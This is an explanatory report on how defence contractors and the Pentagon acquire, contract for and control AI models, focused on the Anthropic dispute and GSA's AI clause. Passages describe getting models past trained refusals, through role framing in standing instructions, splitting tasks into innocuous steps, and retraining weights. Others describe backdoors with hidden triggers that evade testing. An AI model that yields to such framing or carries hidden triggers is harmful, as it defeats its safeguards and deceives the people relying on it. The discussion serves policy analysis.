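Meta has a licence and a published acceptable use policy, but it has no customer account to suspend and no record of prompts to inspect. To enforce the policy, it would first have to learn of a breach from a whistleblower, a journalist or the contractor's own advertising. It could then end the licence or sue, but neither step would delete the contractor's copies of the model.

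The developer or cloud provider that runs a rented closed model can filter requests, keep records, close the account or retire the version. A closed model on a classified network falls between these two arrangements. The District Court found that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems.

| | Rented closed model | Closed model on a classified cloud | Open-weight model on the contractor's hardware |
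|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the running copy | Developer or cloud provider | Cloud provider | Contractor |
| Who can keep a record of use | Service operator and contractor | The military and its contractors | Contractor and its customer |
| Who can retrain it | Contractor, if the provider offers this | Contractor, if the developer's terms and the cloud allow it | Contractor |
| What the developer can do about a breach | Suspend the account, or press the cloud provider to do so | Enforce its contract, or withhold the next model | Enforce its licence |
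| What happens if the developer withdraws | Requests can start failing immediately | The installed copy works until someone removes it | The installed copy works indefinitely |

The last two columns differ less than the words "open" and "closed" imply. In both cases, the developer cannot see how the military uses the model or switch it off. The main differences are that the developer of a closed model still has a customer who wants its next version, and that a contractor cannot simply hand the current version to another company.

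A licence can still influence large contractors, because they have lawyers, depend on other software companies and don't want a public dispute over a breach. Scale evidently wanted Meta's permission for Defense Llama even though it already had the weights. A less scrupulous company, or a foreign military, could have used the same weights without asking.

Weapons makers have reasons to choose open-weight models besides avoiding a developer's restrictions. A missile or vehicle may stay in service for decades, while Microsoft typically retires a model version after 18 months. A contractor with its own copy can test one version thoroughly and keep using it. But the contractor has to supply the computers, fix faults itself and do without the strongest closed models. It also becomes responsible for detecting misuse, though it usually has a strong commercial interest in keeping its military customer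 happy.

### Removing Claude

On 25 February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic and before designating the company a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed how much they relied on Claude. It planned to ask all the major weapons makers the same question, according to Axios. The need to ask suggests that the Pentagon had no complete list of where its suppliers used the model.

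Lockheed said it would follow the government's direction and turn to other suppliers, and that it expected "minimal impacts". Smaller companies also moved quickly. Capital Brief reported that Alexander Harstrick, managing partner of the investment firm J2 Ventures, told CNBC that ten defence startups in its portfolio had backed away from using Claude for defence work and begun replacing it. He said most of the firm's companies had large defence contracts and interpreted the requirements very strictly. Their speed is therefore better evidence that they depend on the Pentagon than that they could easily replace Claude.

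On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and add the restriction to all current and future contracts with defence suppliers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned contractors that they might receive such instructions from prime contractors as well as from the government. A small supplier could therefore have to stop using Claude because of a larger company's decision, without hearing from the Pentagon.

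Many of these reactions went further than the law behind the designation required. The law covers technology for national-security systems, including equipment integral to a weapon, but excludes equipment a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). But Defense Secretary Hegseth had first announced a ban on all commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic, so a cautious company had reason to remove more than the law required.

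Trade associations for government contractors described much more disruption than Lockheed did. In a brief to the District Court, they reported terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members that had to re-engineer their products. Some members did not know what to do where "Anthropic-assisted work product is embedded into their offerings". A company can redirect a product's requests from Claude to GPT, but code that Claude helped write stays in the product. To remove it, engineers would have to identify the parts that came from Claude and rewrite them.

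Both accounts came from interested parties. Lockheed wanted to reassure its largest customer, while the associations were asking a court to consider the harm to their members. The accounts may also describe different uses, since replacing a chatbot in an engineering office is easier than rebuilding a product around a new model. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was "simple", but the magazine reported that rewiring everything around them was harder. A senior defence official had predicted to Axios that disentangling Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass".

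None of these companies or associations publicly identified a weapon that would stop working without Claude. They described services, workflows and products in general terms, which suggests that contractors had built Claude mainly into software that supports people's work. Classified programmes could be an exception, and contractors would have little reason to publicise them.

Other suppliers soon benefited. By April, generals, combatant commanders and investors were calling small defence AI companies, according to Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*. That month, after conflicting court decisions, contractors still could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, MeriTalk reported. After a D.C. Circuit ruling in the Pentagon's favour, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products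 entirely (*What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, Law360). A contractor that keeps Claude only for civilian work has to prove that none of it reaches a military product, and some may find it cheaper to use another model for everything.

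## Who holds the contract, and whose terms bind the military?

A defence contractor that builds Claude into a product usually sells it under a contract that Anthropic hasn't signed. This limits what Anthropic can enforce because, under the legal rule of privity, a contract generally gives rights and duties only to its parties. If a developer licenses a model to an integrator, and the integrator sells a system to the Pentagon, the developer has a contract only with the integrator. Courts make an exception for an outsider whom both parties meant to benefit, but they don't assume that the parties meant to do so. A developer that wants this protection should ask the integrator to write it into the Pentagon contract.

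A developer's usage policy binds the military only as a term of a contract. If the developer sells through an intermediary, the policy needs a flow-down clause, which requires a company to repeat a term in its contract with the next party in the chain. The government also uses flow-down clauses to pass its own rules through prime contractors to their suppliers. Because the two sets of terms pass through the same contracts in opposite directions, a company in the middle can end up promising different things to each side.

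### Four kinds of contract

| Contract | Who signs with the Pentagon | How the developer's policy reaches the military | Who can enforce it against the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct award | Developer | The developer negotiates it into the award | Developer |
| Subcontract | Prime contractor, often an integrator | The prime contractor repeats it in its own contract | Prime contractor |
| Cloud service | Cloud provider, or a contractor that rents from it | The customer accepts it as part of the provider's terms or as a separate licence | Cloud provider, or the developer if the Pentagon accepted the developer's own licence |
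| Resale | Reseller | The reseller attaches the developer's licence to the sale | Reseller, and the developer if the licence makes the agency its customer |

A developer with a direct award can negotiate the terms and complain of a breach itself. But a company that sues the US government over a contract can usually win money, not an order that makes an agency stop what it is doing.

A subcontractor generally can't sue the government over the prime contractor's contract. It has to claim against the prime contractor or persuade it to pursue the government on the subcontractor's behalf. Some chains of contracts are longer. In Thunderforge, a restriction on OpenAI's models would probably have to appear in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, Microsoft's with Scale and Scale's with the Pentagon to bind the Pentagon.

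When a military uses a model through a cloud service, who is bound to the developer depends on who opened the account and whose terms apply. If a military office rents Claude on Bedrock itself and accepts Anthropic's terms, the office is bound to Anthropic. If Palantir rents the model and builds it into a platform, Palantir is bound to Anthropic, and the military office's contract is with Palantir.

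Resellers such as Carahsoft, a Virginia company, sell other companies' software to agencies under government contracts that the resellers already hold, so a developer doesn't need to win its own contract. A reseller typically handles the order and the invoice, and doesn't build anything around the model. The sale usually includes the developer's licence, and the wording of that licence determines whether the agency has promised anything to the developer or only to the reseller.

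The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for the civilian government and runs purchasing contracts that the military can also use. It has been questioning what resellers add, and in January 2026 it asked the industry for information on their value and pricing (Edwards, 2026, *GSA Seeks Industry Input on IT Reseller Market Practices*). GSA also negotiates directly with some developers. In August 2025 it announced an agreement with Anthropic to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government. In October 2026 it expanded the agreement to offer federal agencies 40% off usage charges for Claude, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

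### A ban on lethal autonomous use, from developer to military

Suppose a developer bans using its model to select and attack people without human approval. It licenses the model to an integrator, which sells a targeting platform to the Pentagon. A military unit later connects the platform to armed drones and lets the model choose the targets. Assume the attack is legal, so only a contract could forbid it.

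If the integrator repeated the ban in its contract with the Pentagon, the unit has broken a promise to the integrator. The integrator can object and claim for breach, but the developer can do so only if the Pentagon contract gives it that right. Otherwise, the developer has to ask the integrator to act, and the integrator may not want to accuse its largest customer. A careful developer would therefore also make the integrator promise to report breaches and to cut off the users responsible. Without those promises, the integrator could fulfill its contract with the developer by copying the ban into the Pentagon contract, even if it never enforced it.

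If the integrator left the ban out, the Pentagon has promised nothing about autonomous weapons, and the unit has broken no contract. Whether the integrator has broken one depends on its agreement with the developer. If that agreement has a flow-down clause, which requires the integrator to pass the ban on to its customers, the integrator is in breach. If the integrator promised only not to use the model this way itself, it might not be, since the unit was the one that did so. The developer could sue the integrator for breach or refuse to renew the licence, but neither would stop the drones. The developer might also argue that the unit's use was unlicensed, because an integrator can't pass on more rights than it has, but at best it would win money from the government.

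In the remaining version, the integrator attached the ban to its Pentagon contract, but the same contract contains a government clause that permits any lawful use and takes precedence over the supplier's terms. The ban therefore does not prevent the Pentagon from using the model in a legal attack, even though the integrator promised the developer that it would prohibit this use. The integrator can ask the developer to relax the ban, switch to another model or give up the sale.

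The override doesn't change the developer's contract, so the developer still has its claim against the integrator. A better flow-down clause wouldn't have helped, because the Pentagon never agreed to be bound by it. But the government has made the ban a burden for the integrator, which now has a reason to press for its removal or choose a developer without one.

### What Anthropic's partners agreed to

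The public record shows that Anthropic's partners had agreed to a usage policy for their Pentagon work, which establishes the first step of this chain for Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 this policy was looser than Anthropic's commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection, but it always kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described the policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

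Much less is public about the second step, the partners' own contracts with the Pentagon. The best clue is a memo of 2 March 2026 in which Emil Michael argued for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He complained that the company's leaders had questioned a military use of Claude that was clearly allowed under "the Terms of Service of their existing contract with our Prime contractor".

This sentence is good evidence of how the arrangement was structured, because a senior Pentagon official identified the relevant terms as part of a contract between Anthropic and another company, which dealt with the Pentagon as prime contractor. The memo doesn't name that company, but it is most likely Palantir, since Claude reached Maven through Palantir's platform.

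Michael's argument is weaker evidence about whether the terms bound the Pentagon. He argued that the use complied with Anthropic's terms, and didn't argue that they were irrelevant to the Pentagon. He could have made this argument whether or not the prime contractor had repeated the terms in its own contract. He was also writing to justify a penalty, and his case was stronger if Anthropic had objected to something its own terms allowed.

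Someone in the military may also have accepted Anthropic's policy on a settings page when turning on Claude in Palantir's software. But this might not have bound the Pentagon, because normally only officials with contracting authority can bind it.

In practice, both sides treated the restrictions as real. The District Court said they had been the status quo for two years, and the Pentagon later put considerable effort into removing them. This conduct doesn't show whether the Pentagon itself had promised to follow the policy or only relied on a prime contractor that had.

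Anthropic's lawsuit didn't resolve whose terms bind the military, because the company never claimed that the Pentagon had broken the usage policy. The suit's five counts concerned free speech, due process, the separation of powers and administrative law. In August 2026 the court ruled for Anthropic on most of them, and found it undisputed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers.

### The direct agreement of July 2025

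Anthropic also had a direct contract with the Pentagon, awarded in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million. As a party to that contract, Anthropic could raise a breach without going through anyone else.

Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon didn't replace its contracts with partners, so it was the Pentagon's contractor for some work and a supplier to other contractors for the rest. Michael's memo placed the disputed use under the prime contractor's arrangement, so Anthropic's largest known Pentagon award apparently didn't govern the most contentious known use of its model. The agreement under which the military received a copy of the model governs the use of that copy.

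In the talks over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon proposed an "all lawful uses" term that would have covered its contractors and subcontractors as well as the department itself. If Anthropic had signed, an integrator could have cited that permission even though its own contract with Anthropic contained the two bans. Depending on the exact wording, one direct contract might have loosened the restrictions in several indirect ones.

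Because the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating directly, they could try to write more precise terms. Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. On the last day, after the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael wrote that they were "very close". A developer that reaches the military only through an integrator has no such direct negotiations unless it asks for them, and the integrator's lawyers may settle the wording without it.

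Anthropic and the Pentagon also disagreed about exceptions. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. In his memo, Michael described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

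Both descriptions are partly right. A party to a contract can always agree to waive a term, and offering to do so makes the term less strict. But if the military needs the exception during a fight, it has to wait for a company to respond. An integrator in the middle would complicate this further. It could tell the Pentagon that it wouldn't enforce the ban on a particular day, but unless the developer also agreed, the integrator would be breaking its own promise to the developer.

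### "Any lawful use" becomes a standard term

On 9 January 2026, during these talks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department. He instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into "any DoW [Department of War] contract through which AI services are procured". The instruction appeared under a heading that rejected "utopian idealism" in favour of "hard-nosed realism".

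The wording covers awards to developers as well as contracts with resellers and with Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon and Scale, through which the Pentagon buys AI services. Each of these companies would have to promise that the military can use the AI for anything the law allows.

Such a promise wouldn't bind the developer. An integrator that signs the new term while its licence from the developer still contains a ban is in the same position as the one in the override example. To protect itself, it needs the developer to accept "any lawful use" as well. A developer that has never negotiated with the Pentagon could therefore receive the Pentagon's demand from an integrator, as a condition of keeping its model in the integrator's product.

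Hegseth addressed his instruction to the department's own officials. It didn't change existing contracts by itself, and such a change normally needs the contractor's agreement. The term spreads as the Pentagon signs, renews and amends its contracts. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, refused the term, and on 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept it.

The two sides agreed that the military has to obey the law, and Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon, rather than a private company, makes military decisions. They disagreed about whether the law limits this product enough. Amodei argued that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". His objection to lethal autonomous warfare was that Claude wasn't reliable enough, which didn't depend on the state of the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable"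 but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

A supplier that limits how its product may be used does not ordinarily have a veto over its customer, who can buy something else. The Pentagon's objection to such limits is stronger when a model is already inside an operational system and the replacement isn't ready, as with Maven in early 2026. The "any lawful use" term removes that problem for the Pentagon by settling which uses are allowed before a model is installed. It also means the developer's judgement about what its model can safely do has no contractual effect unless the law imposes the same limits.

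### GSA's first draft

GSA has been writing its own AI clause for government contracts. The clause is separate from Hegseth's instruction, but it could cover military offices that buy through GSA, because the March 2026 draft applied to any organisation entitled to do so. That draft appeared three days after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, trace an earlier version to January, so the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic can't be the only reason for the clause.

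The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have made contractors grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the AI also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. The draft didn't require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, so a developer could apparently have left in place a refusal trained into the model, while an integrator would have had to remove a filter that enforced the same rule.

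GSA's clause defined a "service provider" as a company that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI but isn't a party to the government contract. The clause would prevail over any conflicting service provider policies. GSA couldn't bind an outside company just by mentioning it, so it made the contractor responsible for the service provider's compliance.

The contractor also had to grant the licence, even when another company owned the model. An integrator or reseller would have needed to get those rights from the developer before promising them to the government. This is the override from the worked example, written into standard terms for a large part of the federal market.

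The draft let the agency and the contractor agree, order by order, to revise the paragraph that contained the licence and the ban on refusals. An agency that was content with a developer's usage policy could therefore have accepted it. But the developer would have needed the contractor to request the change, and the contractor had little to gain from offering a customer fewer rights than the standard terms provided.

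### Four roles in the June draft

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and asked for comments by 3 August. The agency replaced the licence for any lawful purpose with rights "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, as Letson and colleagues quote the text. A developer's ban on a use could therefore survive if the purpose described in the contract didn't include that use. But the narrower licence might make little difference if an agency ordered something as broad as "decision support for all missions".

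Lawyers disagreed over whether the June draft kept the March language's ban on policy-based refusals. Letson and colleagues counted the ban among the provisions that were largely unchanged, while Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, read the draft as dropping it. The clause would still have taken precedence over conflicting commercial terms.

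The largest structural change was a set of four supply-chain roles, each with its own flow-down clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) gives the definitions, which fit the arrangement that put Claude on the Secret network fairly well:

| Role in the June draft | What the company does | Closest match for Claude on Palantir's platform |
|---|---|---|
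| Developer | Designs, trains or makes available the underlying model | Anthropic |
| System operator | Hosts and runs the model on cloud infrastructure | Amazon Web Services |
| System integrator | Selects, configures and adapts the model for a particular use | Palantir |
| Service provider | Delivers the finished application to government users | Palantir |

A company with more than one role would have been subject to more than one flow-down clause. The prime contractor could pass on the requirements in its contracts with the other companies or collect attestations that they had met them. It also had to tell the government within 72 hours of learning that any of those companies had failed to comply.

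Separating the companies that control different things gave a more realistic picture of how the government gets AI than treating them as a single "service provider". It also clarified the problem for an integrator acting as prime contractor, which can rewrite its own prompts but can't make Anthropic or OpenAI accept new terms.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement raised this objection on behalf of companies that sell to the government in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that an integrator "lacks the technical access or contractual leverage" to force a model supplier to comply. The proposed clause required contractors to certify within 30 days whether a model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies, which suppliers typically don't tell their customers. The coalition wanted GSA to excuse a contractor whose supplier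 had refused to cooperate.

Its members would benefit from having less liability, but both the objection and the government's answer follow directly from privity. The government has no contract with the developer either, so if it excused the prime contractor, a developer could refuse a requirement and no one would be responsible to the government for meeting it. By holding the prime contractor responsible, GSA gave it a reason to choose suppliers that would accept the terms, which favours developers with fewer restrictions of their own.

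PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the flow-down obligations for developers of open-weight models unworkable. A contractor that downloads such a model has no negotiated agreement with the developer to which a new clause could be added. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections to the draft, including its treatment of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

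### The clause in force

GSA announced the final version on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its usual regulations that it can use at once. The deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a permanent rule, which would require another round of public comment. GSA hasn't set dates for that. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in a November update to its main purchasing programme.

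GSA removed the four roles. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the requirements now pass to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data. The agency counts a supplier as a subcontractor only if it handles that data itself. An Nvidia executive had argued for this approach during the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

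The clause prevails over conflicting terms of service and other commercial agreements, including click-through agreements, so an administrator who accepts a usage policy on a settings page wouldn't override it. The clause leaves in place usage restrictions that don't conflict with it, but a developer can no longer rely on its standard terms to settle a disagreement in contracts that contain the clause.

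GSA partly accepted the objection about open models. Prime contractors don't have to pass on the foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The exemption doesn't cover Llama and similar models, whose developers publish only the weights, so these remain awkward for contractors. Contractors must now use "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors, instead of the due diligence required in the June draft.

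The new definition probably leaves out a developer in Anthropic's position on the Pentagon's classified systems, because Anthropic didn't handle the prompts or answers. Under a similar arrangement bought through GSA, Amazon and Palantir would handle government data and receive the flow-down terms, while Anthropic might not. The prime contractor would still have to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions accurately. It could configure the model itself, but it would need the developer's help to train it. It could demand that help only if its contract with the developer provided for it.

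## Who can change how a deployed model behaves?

Training and configuration change different parts of an AI system, and different companies usually control them. If a government customer complains that a model refuses requests, the contractor can rewrite its own instructions to the model in an afternoon. But if the refusals come from the model's training, the contractor may have to wait for the developer's next version.

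The table lists who can change seven parts of a system under four arrangements: the developer's own service, a cloud provider's copy on a classified network, an integrator's platform built on such a copy, and an open-weight model on a contractor's own machines.

| Part | Developer's own service | Classified cloud service | Integrator's platform | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Developer, before delivery; afterwards a contractor, if the developer's terms and the cloud allow retraining | As for the cloud underneath | Anyone with a copy |
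| Trained refusals | Developer | Developer, in the next version; a contractor, if it can retrain the model | As for the cloud underneath | Anyone with a copy, by retraining |
| Standing instructions | Developer, with additions from the customer | Whoever builds the application | Integrator and the customer's builders | Whoever runs the model |
| Input and output filters | Developer | Cloud provider, often with some settings for the customer | Cloud provider, plus any checks the integrator or customer adds | Whoever runs the model |
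| Connected data | Customer, within the limits of the service | Customer and its contractors | Customer grants access; integrator supplies the connections | Whoever runs the model |
| Tools and permissions | Developer supplies the means; customer chooses what to connect | Customer and its contractors | Customer's builders and administrators, within the integrator's software | Whoever runs the model |
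| Version | Developer | Cloud provider offers and retires versions; the military approves them | Integrator and the customer's administrators, from what the cloud offers | Whoever runs the model |

These entries describe technical control, and a contract may still forbid a change that a company can make. The two middle columns are mostly based on what Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir publish about their standard services, and a particular classified system may have different settings.

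The first two rows are nearly identical because a trained refusal is part of the weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model tends to decline certain requests, and the same weights also produce its useful answers. An engineer therefore has no separate list of banned topics to delete. To remove the refusals, someone has to train the model further, as Scale did when it turned Llama into Defense Llama.

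Configuration can still affect whether a model refuses. A model that declines a stranger's question about explosives may answer if its standing instructions describe the user as a bomb-disposal officer. An integrator can also split a task into steps, such as summarising reports and then comparing dates, so that no single prompt indicates the overall purpose. These methods don't change the model's weights, and they don't always work.

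### Tracing a refusal to its cause

Suppose an analyst who tracks deliveries to foreign depots asks which depot the enemy would find hardest to replace, and gets a refusal. The model's training may have led it to treat the question as a request for help in choosing a target. A filter on the cloud platform may have misclassified the question as a threat and blocked it before it reached the model. Or someone may have written a standing instruction that limits the assistant to questions about supplies.

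If the analyst gets a vague answer instead, the likely causes are different. The application may not have given the model any records about spare parts or repair crews, perhaps because the analyst lacks permission to see them. Or the administrators may have switched to a newer version of the model that interprets the same instructions more cautiously.

The analyst can't easily tell these causes apart, and each has a different remedy. A builder in the unit can edit the instruction. Administrators can grant access to the records, or return to the older version if the cloud still offers it. The cloud provider has final control over the filter. Only a trained refusal might require the developer's help, and only if better instructions don't fix it.

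Intermediaries can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights, for example by letting it send a drone without human confirmation. Before delivery, a developer can't test its model with every tool that an integrator or military unit might later connect to it.

### Claude Gov after delivery

Readers can check several entries in the table's second column against the court record on Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic only supplied the model and could not access, alter or shut it down afterwards. Deployed models were also static, meaning their weights did not change with use. To update a model, Anthropic has to train a new one that completely replaces it, whereas a conventional software company can patch a few lines of code.

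The record also supports the entry on filters. According to the District Court, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the real-time layer only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. It can't stop a prompt or change an answer. Anthropic therefore has no working filter on Claude Gov, although a cloud provider or integrator could add its own.

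These findings rest on declarations from two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Both had an interest in showing that the company was harmless. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems, so they were well placed to find a remote connection if one existed. The government offered no evidence of one, and its lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in their argument. The findings are therefore fairly secure for Claude Gov. They don't necessarily apply to other developers, since OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly includes a "safety layer".

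The court said little about standing instructions, connected data and tools. Anthropic's limited role implies that the company doesn't control them, but Palantir's documentation is better evidence of who does.

### Who can switch it off

Anthropic has much more power over the models it serves to ordinary customers. On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whether inside or outside the US. Anthropic responded within days by pausing both models for everyone, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

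Customers can also switch a model off without the developer's help. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management announced that it had blocked Claude "effective immediately". The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to stop staff using Anthropic's tools. The District Court later ruled the order and most of the agencies' actions unlawful, but the speed of those actions shows how easily a customer can cut off a chatbot.

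The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. It could presumably have blocked the model sooner, but anything in Maven that relied on it would have stopped working before a replacement was ready. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the Pentagon wanted another supplier. Anthropic's help might have made the change smoother, but the Pentagon and its contractors would still have had to disconnect Claude and connect a new model.

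### Testing a new version

When cloud providers and the Pentagon test a new Claude model, they compare its behaviour with model baselines and with people's responses to the same prompts. Anthropic's role is limited to responding to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The Pentagon then decides whether and when to deploy the model.

This procedure works well for finding ordinary changes in behaviour. If a new version refuses a kind of question the old one answered, or misreads a common type of report, testers who use realistic prompts will probably notice. They can then ask Anthropic for a different model or keep the current one.

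The tests are less suited to finding behaviour that someone has hidden. A developer could in principle train a backdoor into a model, for example by making it give false answers only when a particular phrase, name or date appears in a prompt. Testers can try thousands of prompts without including the trigger, and nobody can read the weights of a large model the way an engineer reads a program.

The procedure the District Court described applies to new models, not to every later change in the configuration around them. An integrator might rewrite the standing instructions or connect a new database after the Pentagon has approved the model. The Pentagon may check such changes under its ordinary rules for military software, but the court had no reason to examine that. A careful unit would rerun its test questions after each change, because a new instruction can alter the answers as much as a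 new version of the model can.

### The Pentagon's fears about Claude

Emil Michael, by contrast, wrote in a memo of 2 March 2026 that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic and might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

The memo did not explain how Anthropic could do any of this to a copy on the Pentagon's systems, or discuss the tests that the Pentagon and its contractors run on each new model. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael's office. Michael said that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for such assessments of AI. Even so, the main evidence of a technical danger came from one side's negotiator, one business day after Defense Secretary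 Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

Michael's account changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March 2026 he declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic had described its lack of access, he filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". The District Court treated this as a concession that the fear of interference during an operation had been unfounded.

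A model's weights don't change with use, so Michael's warning about degradation is wrong about them. But the answers from a complete system can still get worse. If a unit connects an unreliable database, Claude will base its answers on unreliable records. If a supplier of satellite reports changes its format, the model may start to misread them. In either case, a user might reasonably say the model got worse, but the people who can cause and correct these problems work for the military or its contractors.

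The fear of a hidden backdoor lasted longest, and it is technically more plausible than the others because a backdoor requires no access after delivery. The government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivering it, to suit the company's own moral and policy views, and called this "model poisoning". Anthropic can't send prompts to Claude Gov, so something in the military's ordinary work, such as the name of a country, would have to trigger any hidden behaviour, which would make sabotage harder to target but not impossible.

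However, the Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to. It had started auditing the Anthropic technology already on its systems, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found anything malicious. They also offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss a vulnerability. According to the court, they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

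That concession matters for the models that replaced Claude, because the Pentagon can't read the weights of GPT or Grok any more easily. Downloading an open-weight model wouldn't solve the problem, since its developer could have hidden a backdoor before publishing it. The government argued that Anthropic was different because it had lost the government's trust, and cited the company's public criticism, its insistence on usage limits, its questions about one military operation, and a few refusals at a civilian health agency.

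### Influence through training and later versions

Anthropic still decides how Claude behaves when it is delivered. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) described two ways the company does this through training. It has disabled particular tasks, such as helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written constitution, a set of principles about matters such as privacy, political freedom and the balance between helpfulness and avoiding harm. The finished copy an integrator receives includes the results of both.

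A broad principle, such as respect for privacy, can affect military work in ways that are hard to predict. It might change how a model answers when an intelligence analyst asks it to work out where somebody lives. A ban on helping to make nerve gas, by contrast, covers a fairly clear set of requests. Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 as a set of custom models for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, operational support and strategic planning, according to The Washington Times (2025). Custom training lets the company reduce conflicts between a model's principles and military work before delivery, but the company decides how far to reduce them.

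Training is a poor way to enforce the two bans in Anthropic's usage policy, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, because a model has only its prompt to go on. If Palantir's software asks Claude to match two lists of names, the prompt may not indicate whether the people are American or what will happen to them. If another program turns Claude's answer into an order to fire, Claude may have no information about that program. Anthropic could train Claude to treat every list of names as suspect, but it would then refuse much legitimate work. This helps explain why the District Court could describe the policy as purely contractual even though Anthropic trains other limits into the model.

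The D.C. Circuit gave this influence more weight than the District Court had. On 25 September 2026 it upheld a separate designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped the model "on more than one occasion" from performing tasks government users requested. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude when it trains each new version and that the Pentagon can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

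The two courts reached different results mainly because they applied different laws. The law before the District Court concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. The D.C. Circuit majority held that this requires no bad motive, so even well-meant training could qualify. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the District Court's conclusions under the narrower definition. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read "manipulate" as covering deceptive acts, not restrictions that a contractor openly announces. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United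 States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

A frozen model loses value. An approved copy of Claude will have the same refusals and abilities next year, but rival models will have improved, and the cloud provider may have retired the version. The Pentagon therefore needs new versions from someone. The developer can change the model's behaviour in each new version, and the Pentagon can test the result and reject it. A new version reaches a classified network only if the developer agrees to supply it and the Pentagon accepts it.

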